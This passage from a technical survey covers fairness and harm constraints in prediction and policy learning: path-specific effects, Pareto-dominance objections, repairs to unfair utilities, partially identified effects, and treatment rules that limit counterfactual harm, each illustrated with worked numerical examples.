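In the paper's main example, X is uniform between −2 and 2, and the chance that S=1 is expit(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75s, so Θ is 0.75. At a given x, the average squared weight is 2 + e^x + e^(−x). Averaging over X gives σ²(D) = 2 + sinh 2, or about 5.63, so the constraint raises the mean squared error by 0.75²/5.63 = 0.10. A simpler fix, predicting for everybody as if S were 0, lowers the prediction by 0.75 for the half of people with S=1 and raises the mean squared error by 0.75²/2 = 0.28.

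| X | Share with S=1 | Change in prediction, S=1 | Change in prediction, S=0 | Gap that remains (S=1 minus S=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −1.12 | +0.15 | −0.52 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.15 | +1.12 | −0.52 |

The original gap was 0.75 at every X, but the corrected gap is zero only on average. People with S=1 still get higher predictions than people with S=0 when X is between −1.2 and 1.2, which covers 60 percent of the population, and lower predictions outside that range. A person with S=1 and X=−2 loses 1.12, which is more than the whole effect.

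The analyst could also predict from X alone. S then has no effect on anybody's prediction, and the cost is 0.107. The optimal correction lowers the cost by only 0.007, and it does so by leaving a gap at almost every value of X.

The optimal correction's advantage over leaving out S is larger when the groups overlap less. If the chance that S=1 is expit(2x), the performance loss is 0.036 with the optimal correction and 0.068 when S is left out. But only 2 percent of people at X=−2 have S=1, and their predictions fall by 2.7. The paper calls the small overall loss under thin overlap a "blessing of positivity violations", but it also warns that the correction falls mostly on some groups. It suggests considering constraints that hold for each kind of person. In this example, such a constraint gives the same predictions as leaving out S.

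If only the direct path is forbidden, the weights also include the ratio of mediator probabilities from the fair-world method. Suppose an analyst trains a model to imitate the hotline's screeners in the earlier example, where race has a direct effect of 10 points on the chance of a visit. The weight is 2.8 for a Black family without a prior report, 1.2 for a Black family with one, and −2 for any white family, so σ²(D) is 4.32.

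| Families | No prior report: original | No prior report: corrected | Prior report: original | Prior report: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 24.6% | 60% | 64.6% |
| Black | 30% | 23.5% | 70% | 67.2% |

The correction is largest for Black families without a prior report, because their records look most like those of white families. The direct effect averages the remaining gaps over white families' records, 0.7 × (−1.1) + 0.3 × 2.6, which is about zero. Black families with a prior report still have a higher predicted chance of a visit than white families with one.

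For yes/no outcomes scored by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the paper multiplies each correction by ψ\*(1 − ψ\*), so predictions near 50 percent move more than those with the same weight near 0 or 100 percent. Since ψ\* appears on both sides of this equation, the analyst solves it for a range of Lagrange multipliers and keeps the one that brings the estimated effect closest to zero.

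In practice, the analyst has to estimate ψ₀, D and Θ. Minimizing error requires good estimates of all three, but the analyst can remove the forbidden effect even with wrong predictions, as long as the weights are right and the effect subtracted is the effect of S on those predictions. If the predictions are wrong, an estimate computed from real outcomes measures something other than that effect. In simulations with a misspecified outcome model and up to 1,600 cases, estimators based on the model's own predictions removed the forbidden effect in large samples. An estimator that weighted the real outcomes did not, and one that combined both approaches seemed to leave some of the effect in place.

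### From predictions to policies

A prediction can change by any amount, and squared error penalizes many small changes less than a few large ones with the same total. A policy either acts on a case or doesn't, so the λ rule reverses some decisions and keeps the rest. Both methods change the cases where removing a unit of the forbidden effect reduces performance the least.

If types of case vary continuously, the first decisions to reverse are those where the total effect is close to zero. The first reductions in the path effect then cause almost no loss, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the reduction, as it does for predictions. In the example with four groups of users, no group had a total effect near zero, so even the first reduction lost half a click for each click removed from the path effect.

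Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use squared error to learn a policy, with the limit on adverse events described earlier. Let B(x) be the average benefit of treating a patient of type x, and R(x) the rise in the chance of the adverse event. They don't search over treatment rules directly. They fit a score ψ(x) between −1 and 1 that is as close as possible to B(x) in squared error, with a price λ on the added risk, and convert the score into a probability of treatment. The simplest conversion is (1 + ψ)/2. If the limits on the score don't bind, the best score is then

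ψ(x) = B(x) − λR(x)/4,

which has the same form as the fair prediction, with R in place of D.

The conversion makes the problem easier to solve, but it reduces the gain beyond what the limit itself does. Suppose that half of patients have a benefit of 0.4 and an added risk of 0.1, the other half have a benefit of 0.2 and an added risk of 0.3, and the average added risk may not exceed 0.1. The λ rule treats all of the first type and a third of the second, for a gain of 0.233. With the conversion, the best score that meets the limit is 0.3 for the first type and −0.1 for the second, so the policy treats 65 percent of the first type and 45 percent of the second, for a gain of 0.175. The other conversions that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues consider give a lower probability of treatment at every score between −1 and 1.

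The PLUC algorithm builds the score from simple functions of the patient's record, adding one at a time (the Frank-Wolfe method). It alternates these steps with corrections to the estimated benefits and risks, so that the quantity it minimizes stays close to the true one. It repeats this for a grid of penalties on added risk and conversions from score to treatment probability, then keeps the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose estimated added risk is within the limit. If no policy is within the limit, it returns the policy of treating nobody. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the Frank-Wolfe steps converge and test the method on synthetic data.

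Even if the computation converges, a policy can meet the limit in the estimates but not among future patients. The selected policy will often have an estimated risk close to the limit. If the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the true risk will then exceed the limit about half the time. Cerulli describes a related proof by Sun that, when a programme's costs are uncertain, no method of learning from data can guarantee both near-optimal welfare and staying within the budget across a wide range of populations. A more cautious analyst can aim for a stricter limit and accept a lower value.

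Adapting PLUC to a path effect means replacing R(x) with the indirect effect IE(x), which is harder to estimate and can be negative, as it was for the cooking viewers. Negative values violate PLUC's assumption that treatment always raises the risk. As a result, the set of scores that meet the limit may not be convex except under the simplest conversion, and the optimization may have several solutions.

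### An alternative that everyone prefers

People who care about fairness may accept a loss in value, but *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* claims that causal fairness constraints almost always lead to policies that are worse even for people who want more diversity. The argument uses Pareto dominance. A policy is Pareto dominated if another policy within the same budget is at least as good in every stakeholder's view and better in at least one's. It is strongly dominated if every stakeholder strictly prefers the other policy.

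The paper's example is college admissions, where the budget is the number of places. The argument has four premises:

- Each stakeholder judges a policy by whom it admits. A stakeholder assigns a utility u(x) to admitting an applicant with record x and adds up the utilities of those admitted.
- Stakeholders may disagree about how much to favour an underrepresented group, but they agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on the order of applicants within each group.
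- The fairness requirement holds exactly, and separately for at least two kinds of applicants.
- Utilities vary smoothly across applicants, with no large cluster at a single value.

If a policy admits a weaker applicant and rejects a stronger one from the same group, swapping them is better for every stakeholder. An undominated policy must therefore have one cutoff for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places to fill, choosing one cutoff determines the other. That choice might satisfy the fairness requirement for one kind of applicant, but it would satisfy the requirement for the others only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break it. The paper proves that for almost every population, in the sense that exceptions have probability zero under any smooth distribution over populations, all policies that meet the requirement are strongly dominated.

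The claim covers path-specific constraints and several other causal definitions of fairness. One exception is the requirement that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. An undominated policy can sometimes meet that requirement.

An invented example shows how a policy can be dominated. A college has 50 places and 100 applicants, 50 from each of two groups. Thirty applicants in the first group and 20 in the second have high scores. High scorers graduate with probability 0.8 and low scorers with probability 0.4. On average, a lottery admits 25 applicants from each group, and 30 of the 50 students graduate. The college could instead admit 24 high scorers from the first group and 26 applicants from the second, made up of all 20 high scorers and six low scorers. An average of 37.6 students would then graduate. Anyone who wants more graduates, more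 students from the second group, or both prefers this policy to the lottery.

The lottery matters because it is the only policy the path constraint allows in the paper's example. The example has 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group, and places for half of the applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The committee sees only race and test score. The forbidden path runs from race through opportunities and test score to the decision. For each combination of race and score, the chance of admission must stay the same if race changes along this path.

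Only a lottery satisfies the constraint. If an applicant of the type with the highest chance of admission were of a different race, their score might be different too, and their chance of admission would be an average over the scores they might then have. The constraint requires this average to equal the highest chance, which is possible only if every score in the average has that chance. Since any score is possible, every applicant of the other race must have the highest chance. The same reasoning, starting from applicants of the other race, shows that everyone else must have it too.

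The conclusion depends on the details of the model. If the data also include age, and race has no effect on age, the college may admit by age but still not by score. If changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college may use two cutoffs that differ by that number. The paper describes such a uniform shift as unrealistic.

### How far the objection reaches

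The objection is weaker when only the direct path from race to the decision is forbidden. If the committee sees only a test score, it can meet that constraint by using the same cutoff for everyone, which also satisfies the efficiency requirement of a single cutoff within each group. Suppose that, among applicants at the cutoff, those from the underrepresented group are a little less likely to graduate. A stakeholder who values diversity just enough to make up the difference would choose this policy, so no other policy dominates it. The theorem doesn't apply here because its smoothness premise also covers the utilities an applicant would have under each race, and with a single score, the utility under one race determines the utility under the other. The problem returns if the committee also sees a résumé score that predicts graduation differently in the two groups, because a race-blind rule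 then can't rank applicants correctly within both groups.

The premise that stakeholders agree on the order of applicants is also restrictive. The paper's utility counts admitted students who graduate, even if they would have graduated elsewhere. In its simulated data, an applicant with average preparation for the underrepresented group (a value of 0) has a 50 percent chance of graduating if admitted and 38 percent if rejected. For a very well-prepared applicant (a value of 3), the chances are 95 and 92 percent. A stakeholder who wants more people to graduate from any college would therefore reverse the paper's order and rank the first applicant above the second. The theorem could be applied separately to stakeholders who all use that ranking, but it doesn't guarantee a single alternative that they and the stakeholders who use the paper's order would both prefer.

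"Every stakeholder" means everyone who judges the intake as a whole by a utility of the assumed kind. This doesn't include the applicants themselves. In the small example, low scorers from the first group have an even chance of getting a place under the lottery and no chance under the alternative.

A more basic reply is that the constraint is a right, not a preference about results. An applicant who objects to being rejected because of race objects to the reason for the decision, and two policies that admit the same people can have different reasons. The American appeals court quoted earlier also asked about the employer's reason. Someone who holds this view doesn't judge policies by adding up utilities, so the first premise doesn't describe them, and a better intake wouldn't show that the constraint was wrong.

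This reply is more convincing for the direct path than for the indirect one. The lottery gives the underrepresented group fewer places and fewer graduates than the college could achieve with another policy. If the members of that group would prefer the other policy, it is unclear whom the right protects. Defenders of the constraint could answer that each applicant holds the right individually and that a majority of the group can't waive it for the others.

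The result is also weaker when the constraint tolerates a small effect. The proof relies on a tiny change in the population breaking an exact equality, but a looser requirement can still hold after such a change, so for some populations an undominated policy will meet it. How much value the tolerance recovers depends on the case. Suppose that changing an applicant's race in the small example would redraw their score at random from the other group's scores, so that a strict constraint again forces a lottery. If each applicant's chance of admission may differ by up to 10 points from what it would be under the other race, the college can admit about 60 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers. About 32 of those admitted graduate, compared with 30 in the lottery and 40 without the constraint. The tolerance recovers a fifth of the loss, but the policy is still dominated.

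The paper recommends dropping the constraint and putting the preference for diversity into the utility. For a bound on an average path effect, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. By the λ rule, the best policy under such a bound also maximizes a utility that subtracts λ for each unit of path effect, so a stakeholder with that utility would not consider the policy dominated. However, this penalty depends on how the decision affects the outcome along the forbidden path, and the utilities in the admissions example contain no such term.

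### Unfair utilities

A utility can be unjust, in which case a policy's high score on it is not evidence against a constraint. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026) start from unfair utilities in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, but conclude that analysts should repair the utility and leave the policy unconstrained.

The main example is an employer that hires from application material to maximize the number of satisfied customers, which is the quality of an employee's work multiplied by the hours worked. The protected attribute is whether the person will take parental leave. Leave reduces hours, and the employer can partly predict it from age and gender, so the best policy avoids likely leave-takers. Future leave doesn't cause anything in the application, so there is no causal path from leave to the decision. Every policy based on the application therefore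 passes the causal tests, including the one that avoids likely leave-takers.

To detect such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues choose "essential features", which a decision-maker could legitimately use even if they were strongly correlated with the protected attribute. They then ask whether a decision-maker who knows these features would have a higher expected utility by also knowing the protected attribute. If so, the utility is unfair. With quality of work as the essential feature, the employer's utility is unfair by this test, because knowing about leave helps to predict hours.

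The proposed repair to the utility replaces hours W with W − E[W | S], the difference between a person's hours and the average for people with the same leave status. If hours depend only on leave and chance, the expected difference is zero for everyone, so the employer no longer has any incentive to prefer better workers. Adding back the overall average, E[W], restores that incentive and keeps the adjustment for leave.

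Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that causal constraints can forbid fair decisions. Suppose that a school's grades equal ability plus a known bias against one group, with random errors that differ between the groups. Counterfactual fairness, which bans all effects of the attribute on the decision, then forces the college to ignore grades. Jørgensen and colleagues consider it fair to subtract the bias from the grades instead, but this requires using the attribute directly. They argue that path-specific fairness has a similar problem.

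A simulation of the repair uses 100,000 applicants to a mathematics department with 50,000 places. The original utility is the number of admitted students who graduate. Treating the test score as the essential feature leads to a penalty of 0.07 for each admitted student from the majority group.

| | Original utility | Repaired utility |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
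| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The change moves 2,057 places to minority applicants and reduces the number of graduates by 97, or about one for every 21 places moved. The policy still has one cutoff per group, so the Pareto objection doesn't apply to it.

In a second test, on the COMPAS records, the essential feature is whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. The repaired utility subtracts an average of 0.27 for each unit of predicted risk assigned to an African-American defendant, which lowers each such prediction by about 0.135. The average prediction for African-American defendants falls from 0.56 to 0.44, close to the 0.43 for white defendants. The mean squared error rises from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 when predicting the same risk for everyone. The repair loses about a fifth of the reduction in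 error that comes from using the records. Unlike the optimal correction described at the start of the section, it lowers all the group's predictions by about the same amount.

The choice of essential features can determine the result, much as the choice of forbidden paths does. In the admissions test, the original utility is already fair if graduation is the essential feature. Jørgensen and colleagues reject that choice because, if the college had only test scores to go on, the best policy would require higher scores from minority applicants. They ultimately judge a fairness definition by whether it matches intuitions about particular cases.

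A fair utility also doesn't guarantee a fair policy. If an employer hiring for heavy work knows only applicants' hair length, which is correlated with strength through sex, the best policy under a fair utility is to hire by hair length. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this result, arguing that no policy based on that information would be clearly better.

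## Constraints on effects that the data do not identify

An analyst can calculate how much a path constraint reduces the best achievable expected outcome only if the data identify the effect along the constrained path. Often they don't, because there is a hidden common cause or a recanting witness, or because cross-world independence fails. The standard formula still gives an estimate in these cases, but it can be completely wrong.

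Suppose each user of the recommender has one of two tastes, M=0 or M=1. The hidden trait U is the taste a user arrives with, and half of users arrive with each taste. The old ranking doesn't change tastes, so M(0) = U. The new ranking switches every user to the other taste, so M(1) = 1 − U. Users click only on what is new to them, so Y=1 (a click) if a user's current taste differs from U, and Y=0 otherwise. The ranking affects clicks only by changing tastes.

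Nobody clicks under the old ranking, and everybody clicks under the new one. A user who saw the new ranking but kept their old taste wouldn't click, so Y(1, M(0)) is 0 for everyone. The direct effect is therefore 0, and the indirect effect through taste is 1.

The operator's records contain the ranking, the user's taste under that ranking and the clicks, but not U. Under either ranking, half of users have each taste, and users of the new ranking always click, whatever their taste. The formula therefore gives E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which makes the direct effect 1 and the indirect effect 0. An operator who had banned all gains through tastes would then approve this ranking, although it raises clicks only by changing tastes.

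More records of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. The records would look the same if tastes never changed and the new ranking alone made everybody click. They would also look the same if the population mixed the two kinds of user, and the indirect effect would then be the share of users whose tastes switch. The effect is therefore partially identified, meaning that the data only bound it between 0 and 1.

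The operator could learn U and the switch by asking users about their tastes before introducing the new ranking. An experiment that assigned tastes at random would show that users of the new ranking click only half the time, which would rule out the possibility that the ranking alone makes everybody click. But in the earlier example of users with an unrecorded liking for quarrels, even that experiment would have revealed nothing.

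### Uncertain objectives and uncertain constraints

When the data leave the objective uncertain, the analyst may choose a worse policy and lose some value, but the policy still respects its limits. Sometimes there is no loss, because an analyst who may choose any rule needs only the sign of the effect for each type of case, as D'Adamo (2023) points out in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*.

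Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, study how to choose a medical treatment policy when some patients may die. Outcomes such as cognitive function don't exist for patients who die, so Huang and Jiang judge a policy by its average outcome among patients who would survive with or without treatment. The data only bound that average, because nobody can tell which treated survivors would also have survived untreated. Among the policies under which survival is at least as high as under a benchmark policy, they choose the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the benchmark. If treatment never causes a death, the data determine how a policy affects survival, so a hospital can check the survival requirement even though it doesn't know exactly how good the policy is.

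When the constrained effect is uncertain, nobody can carry out such a check. In the hidden-trait example, years of records under the new ranking would fit both a policy that complies with the ban and one that violates it completely, so neither the operator nor a regulator could use them to show whether the policy complies.

For example, suppose a trial has measured the total effect of the new ranking on each of the four groups of users, but the operator knows only an interval for the effect through tastes. Then the operator also knows only an interval for the direct effect.

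| Group | Total effect | Effect through tastes | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| News | 3 | 3 to 5 | −2 to 0 |
| Sport | 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Cooking | −1 | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

An operator who wants to ignore the path maximizes the direct effect. The sign of that effect is known in every group even though its size is uncertain, so giving the new ranking to music, sport and cooking viewers is best whatever the true values are. This is the same policy the operator would choose if the values were known, and it still gains 1.5 clicks per user.

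Suppose the operator must keep the effect through tastes to at most 0.5 clicks per user. When the effects were known exactly, the policy that ignores the path met this limit exactly. When only intervals are known, its effect through tastes could be as low as (0.5 + 2 − 2.5)/4 = 0 or as high as (1.5 + 4 − 1.5)/4 = 1.0, which is twice the limit.

### Requiring the worst case to comply

A cautious operator can require the bound to hold for every value in the intervals. The effect through tastes is the average of f(X) · IE(X), so it is largest when every group's effect is at the upper end of its interval. Replacing the exact effects with these upper ends gives the same problem as before, so the λ rule still solves it. The policy acts on a group if its total effect minus λ times its upper end is positive.

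With a bound of 0.5, the solution gives the new ranking to all music viewers, all cooking viewers and half of the sport viewers. The effect through tastes is then at most (1.5 + 4/2 − 1.5)/4 = 0.5, and the gain is (3 + 4/2 − 1)/4 = 1.0. The highest gain from a policy that is certain to meet the limit has fallen from 1.5 to 1.0. This loss of half a click comes only from uncertainty, because the true effects may be the same as before. If they are, this policy's effect through tastes is (1 + 3/2 − 2)/4 = 0.125, a quarter of what the limit allows.

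This calculation assumes that all the groups could be at the upper ends of their intervals at once. If a shared cause made that impossible, the worst case would be milder and the operator could gain more. The cooking viewers again offset the others, but the operator can count only on the smallest offset in their interval, 1.5. If their interval had included zero, the operator could not have counted on any offset from them.

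The worst-case problem always has a solution when the bound is zero or more, because the reference policy always complies. It keeps the old ranking for everybody, so it has no effect through tastes, whatever the intervals are. However, the bound may rule out most other policies. In the hidden-trait example, the effect on a user who gets the new ranking could be anything from 0 to 1, so under a bound of 0.1 the operator can give the new ranking to at most a tenth of users.

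### Accepting the best case, or minimizing regret

A permissive operator can approve any policy unless the data prove that it violates the constraint, which means using the lower ends of the intervals. With a bound of 0.5, the best policy then gives the new ranking to everybody except a third of the news viewers and gains 2.0 clicks per user. Its effect through tastes could be as high as 1.83, and would be 1.17 if the true effects were those of the original example. In the hidden-trait example, this operator would give the new ranking to all users even under a complete ban.

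A third approach is to minimize regret, which is the gap between a policy's value and that of the best policy for the true effects. A strict limit doesn't fit this approach, because a violation isn't a loss of value. The operator first has to use tastes to assign a value to the effect, which turns the constraint into part of an uncertain objective.

Suppose the operator subtracts 0.75 clicks for each click gained through tastes. Giving the new ranking to music, sport and cooking viewers is then worthwhile at every value in their intervals. For a news viewer, its net value is between 3 − 0.75 × 5 = −0.75 and 3 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.75 clicks. If all news viewers get the new ranking, or none do, the operator could lose up to 0.75 clicks per news viewer compared with the right decision. If a random half get it, the loss is at most 0.375. D'Adamo credits the economist Charles Manski with the general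 result that minimizing worst-case regret leads to random treatment when the sign of an effect is unclear.

D'Adamo works mainly with rules that don't randomize, and shows that several attitudes to uncertainty all amount to maximizing ordinary welfare with some combination of the interval's two ends in place of the unknown effect. In data from an American job-training programme, allowing for the uncertainty led to substantially different rules about who should take part.

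Minimizing regret gives a reasonable compromise but doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the limit. If the policy treats half of the news viewers, its effect through tastes could be anywhere between 0.375 and 1.625, so an operator who is obliged to keep that effect to at most 0.5 can't use it.

### Constraining something that the data do determine

The operator can also replace the uncertain effect with one that the data identify, such as the change in the distribution of tastes or the interventional effect, in which each person's mediator value is drawn at random from those of similar people.

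Both substitutes fail in the hidden-trait example. Half of users have each taste under either ranking, so the distribution of tastes doesn't change. The interventional effect is also zero, because a taste drawn at random differs from a user's original taste half the time under both rankings. A limit on either quantity is easy to check, but the new ranking satisfies it while changing every user's taste.

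A limit on the mediator also limits the path effect if we assume that everyone's mediator moves in the same direction, if it changes at all. The change in the share of users with the new taste then equals the share of users whose taste changes. Only these users can contribute to the effect through tastes, since Y(1, M(1)) and Y(1, M(0)) are the same for everyone else. If nobody clicks more than 20 times a day and the new ranking shifts the tastes of 5 percent of users, the effect through tastes is at most 1 click per user per day. This bound holds even if tastes and clicks have hidden common causes or cross-world independence fails.

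In the hidden-trait example, half of users switch from taste 0 to taste 1 and the other half switch from 1 to 0, so the assumption is false. An operator needs some reason to believe the assumption, such as knowing that the new ranking only adds items of one kind. The bound is also loose when outcomes can vary a lot, because it allows for every change of taste taking a user from no clicks to the maximum.

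### Harm also combines two worlds

The most developed theory of constraints on unidentified effects concerns harm. In this literature, a treatment harms a person who would do well without it and badly with it. If Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the harm rate is the share of people with Y(0)=1 and Y(1)=0. Like Y(1, M(0)), it depends on what would happen to the same person both with and without treatment, and nobody can observe both.

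Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, explain why someone might care about how many patients a treatment harms. Half of patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 percent survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 80 percent also survive. The treatments have the same average effect, but half of the patients killed by the second would have survived without it, so its harm rate is 10 percent. The first treatment harms nobody, and Richens and colleagues argue that doctors systematically prefer it.

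They define harm more generally as the expected shortfall in a person's utility compared with a default action, and they subtract a penalty for it from the utility that the policy maximizes. Calculating this harm requires a full causal model, including how the same person would respond to each action. When they applied the method to drug doses, the penalty led to significantly less harmful doses without loss of efficacy. They also give a version of the measure that depends on causal paths, for situations in which comparing two outcomes isn't enough.

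Without a full causal model, even a perfect randomized trial leaves the harm rate uncertain. Suppose that 60 percent of untreated people and 70 percent of treated people do well. Treatment might turn 10 percent of people from failures into successes and harm nobody. At the other extreme, it might harm 30 percent and help 40 percent. It can't harm more than 30 percent, because only 30 percent of treated people do badly. In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with treatment, the harm rate lies between

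max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these limits are the tightest possible when applied separately to each type of person and then averaged. It also proves that the data determine the harm rate exactly only when the outcome for each type of person is certain under at least one of the two actions.

Knowing more about people's characteristics narrows the interval. Suppose that half of the population has success rates of 90 percent untreated and 80 percent treated, and the other half has rates of 30 and 60 percent. The overall rates are still 60 and 70 percent, but the harm rate is now 10–20 percent in the first half and 0–30 percent in the second. The overall harm rate is therefore 5–25 percent, so treating everybody must harm some people. In a simulation by Kallus, the interval shrank from 0–50 percent to a single value of 25 percent as the recorded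 characteristics became more predictive.

Kallus applies the method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was finding a job within six months. Moving everybody from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding a job. Without personal characteristics, the data were compatible with the move harming nobody. Once Kallus included them, the lower bound on the share of people harmed was above zero, even allowing for sampling error, so some people who would have found a job with private counselling must fail to find one with public counselling. The method can't identify who these people are.

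### Treatment rules that limit harm

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, learn policies that maximize reward while keeping an upper bound on harm below a limit. They prove that the learned policy's reward approaches the optimum as the data grow. Their upper bound is tighter than Kallus's because they assume that people who would do well untreated are at least as likely as others to do well when treated. If the success rate is 0.6 without treatment and 0.7 with it, the harm rate is at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent under this assumption and at most 30 percent without it. The assumption is plausible if healthier patients do better with or without treatment, but no experiment can test it.

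In *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) derive the best rule when the harm rate H(x) for each type of person is known. Like the λ rule for path effects, it treats a type of person if their average effect minus β · H(x) is positive, where β rises as the limit becomes stricter. Equivalently, a doctor treats a type of patient if the share who benefit is more than 1 + β times the share harmed. In their example, a drug benefits 80 percent of one kind of patient and harms the other 20 percent, and it benefits 60 percent of a second kind and harms nobody. The average effect is 0.6 for both. Patients of the first kind lose the drug once β reaches 3, while those of the second kind get it at any β.

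H(x) is usually uncertain, so Wu and colleagues propose replacing it with its upper limit, with a high quantile of the estimated upper limit to allow for sampling error, or with a limit based on experts' beliefs about the correlation between a person's two outcomes. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose everybody has success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 and the policy may harm at most 5 percent of people.

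| Assumption about the correlation | Highest possible harm rate if treated | Share the policy can treat | Gain in overall success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Zero or positive | 18% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 13.5% | 37% | 3.7 |
| Harm limit dropped | – | 100% | 10 |

Even with the experts' help, the policy gives up almost two thirds of the gain to guard against harm that may not exist.

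Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, extend the theory to several treatments and to people who are already on one of them. Changing nothing always satisfies the limit, because harm is measured against the current treatment. They rank groups of people by the average gain from switching divided by the worst-case harm, and switch groups in that order until the harm reaches its limit. Each group goes straight to its best treatment, even if another treatment would also be an improvement. They prove that there is always an optimal change of this form when outcomes are yes/no and nothing is assumed about the correlation.

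In their numerical example, there are three treatments and two groups of patients, with equal numbers of patients in each of the six combinations. Two of the combinations are already on the best treatment. The others are:

| Patients | Success now | Success on best treatment | Gain (points) | Worst-case harm (points) | Gain per point of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 on treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
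| Group 1 on treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Group 2 on treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Group 2 on treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |

A doctor who ranked patients by gain alone would start with group 1. The harm-aware ranking starts with group 2, because almost everyone in it does well on the best treatment and few could be harmed. If at most one person in 60 may be harmed, the harm-aware ranking can switch every group 2 patient not yet on the best treatment to it, which raises the overall success rate by 11.7 points. Ranking by gain reaches the limit after switching two thirds of the first row, which raises the success rate by 5.6 points.

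### Guarantees from a limited amount of data

Worst-case limits account for effects that no amount of data would identify, but the upper ends of the intervals are still estimates. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a method for randomized experiments with yes/no outcomes. At any sample size, it keeps the chance that a new person is both treated and harmed at or below a chosen level α. If a clinic applies the policy to 1,000 new people with α at 5 percent, the expected number harmed by treatment is at most 50.

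For each person, the method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them, and treats only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. It can't learn from known cases of harm because the data contain none. But anyone harmed by the treatment would succeed without it and fail with it, so anyone who succeeds in the control group or fails in the treatment group might be such a person. Jin and Egami use these people as stand-ins for known cases of harm and choose, for each type of person, the experimental group that gives the more informative stand-ins. The guarantee doesn't require a correct outcome model. If the model is accurate, the policy also approaches the best value possible under the worst-case limit.

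They point out that treating a random share α of people would meet the guarantee trivially, as in the hidden-trait example, so a method's usefulness depends on how many more people it can treat. The probability in the guarantee is an average over experiments as well as over new people, so a policy learned from an unlucky experiment can exceed α. For records in which doctors chose the treatments, the guarantee holds only approximately in large samples, and only if either the model of treatment choice or the model of outcomes is right. They apply their method to an AI system that talks to people to weaken their belief in conspiracy theories.

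Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, limit a simpler quantity, the share of treated patients who do badly, regardless of what would have happened to them otherwise. Data from a well-run trial in the right population identify this share. The paper addresses cases where hidden factors influenced who got treatment or who joined the trial, and the user has to state how much those factors could have distorted the odds of either. The method learns a series of policies on one part of the data, uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on each policy's risk, and aims to keep the true risk within the limit with a probability of, say, 90 percent. One step of the proof is doubtful because it assumes that a policy's risk among the patients used to learn it equals, on average, its risk among new patients, which is usually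 higher.

Limiting the simpler quantity can also exclude patients whom the treatment helps. In an example by Ek and Zachariah, 80 percent of untreated patients do badly at any age, while the share of treated patients who do badly rises from 0 at age 30 to 50 percent at age 80. If ages are evenly spread and at most 20 percent of treated patients may do badly, the best policy treats only patients under 70, although treatment would cut the risk for older patients from 80 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

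Some work on harm also concerns reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards over many steps. *Do no harm* (2024) notes that an agent may start in a state where it can't avoid breaking a safety constraint, so it is unclear how much to penalize the agent. The paper limits the harm the learned policy causes, compared with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the harm in each recorded step, subtracts a penalty for it from the recorded outcome and then applies a version of Q-learning. It proves a limit on the harm rate if few cases lie close to the boundary between decisions. Identification is even harder when effects accumulate over many steps.

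### Whether to limit what nobody can observe

The ordinary optimum treats only types of people whose success rate rises with treatment. For each of these types the lower end of the harm interval is zero, so the recorded data can never prove that the ordinary optimum harms anybody. An operator who accepts the best case can therefore ignore the limit, while one who requires compliance even in the worst case gives up real gains to avoid possible harm that nobody can confirm.

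Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that nobody needs such quantities to detect harm, though they don't object to counterfactual reasoning itself. They respond to an example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. The treatment harms no women, but among men it saves 49 percent and kills 21 percent who would have lived. An experiment alone can't show the 21 percent, so Mueller and Pearl obtain it by adding records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment.

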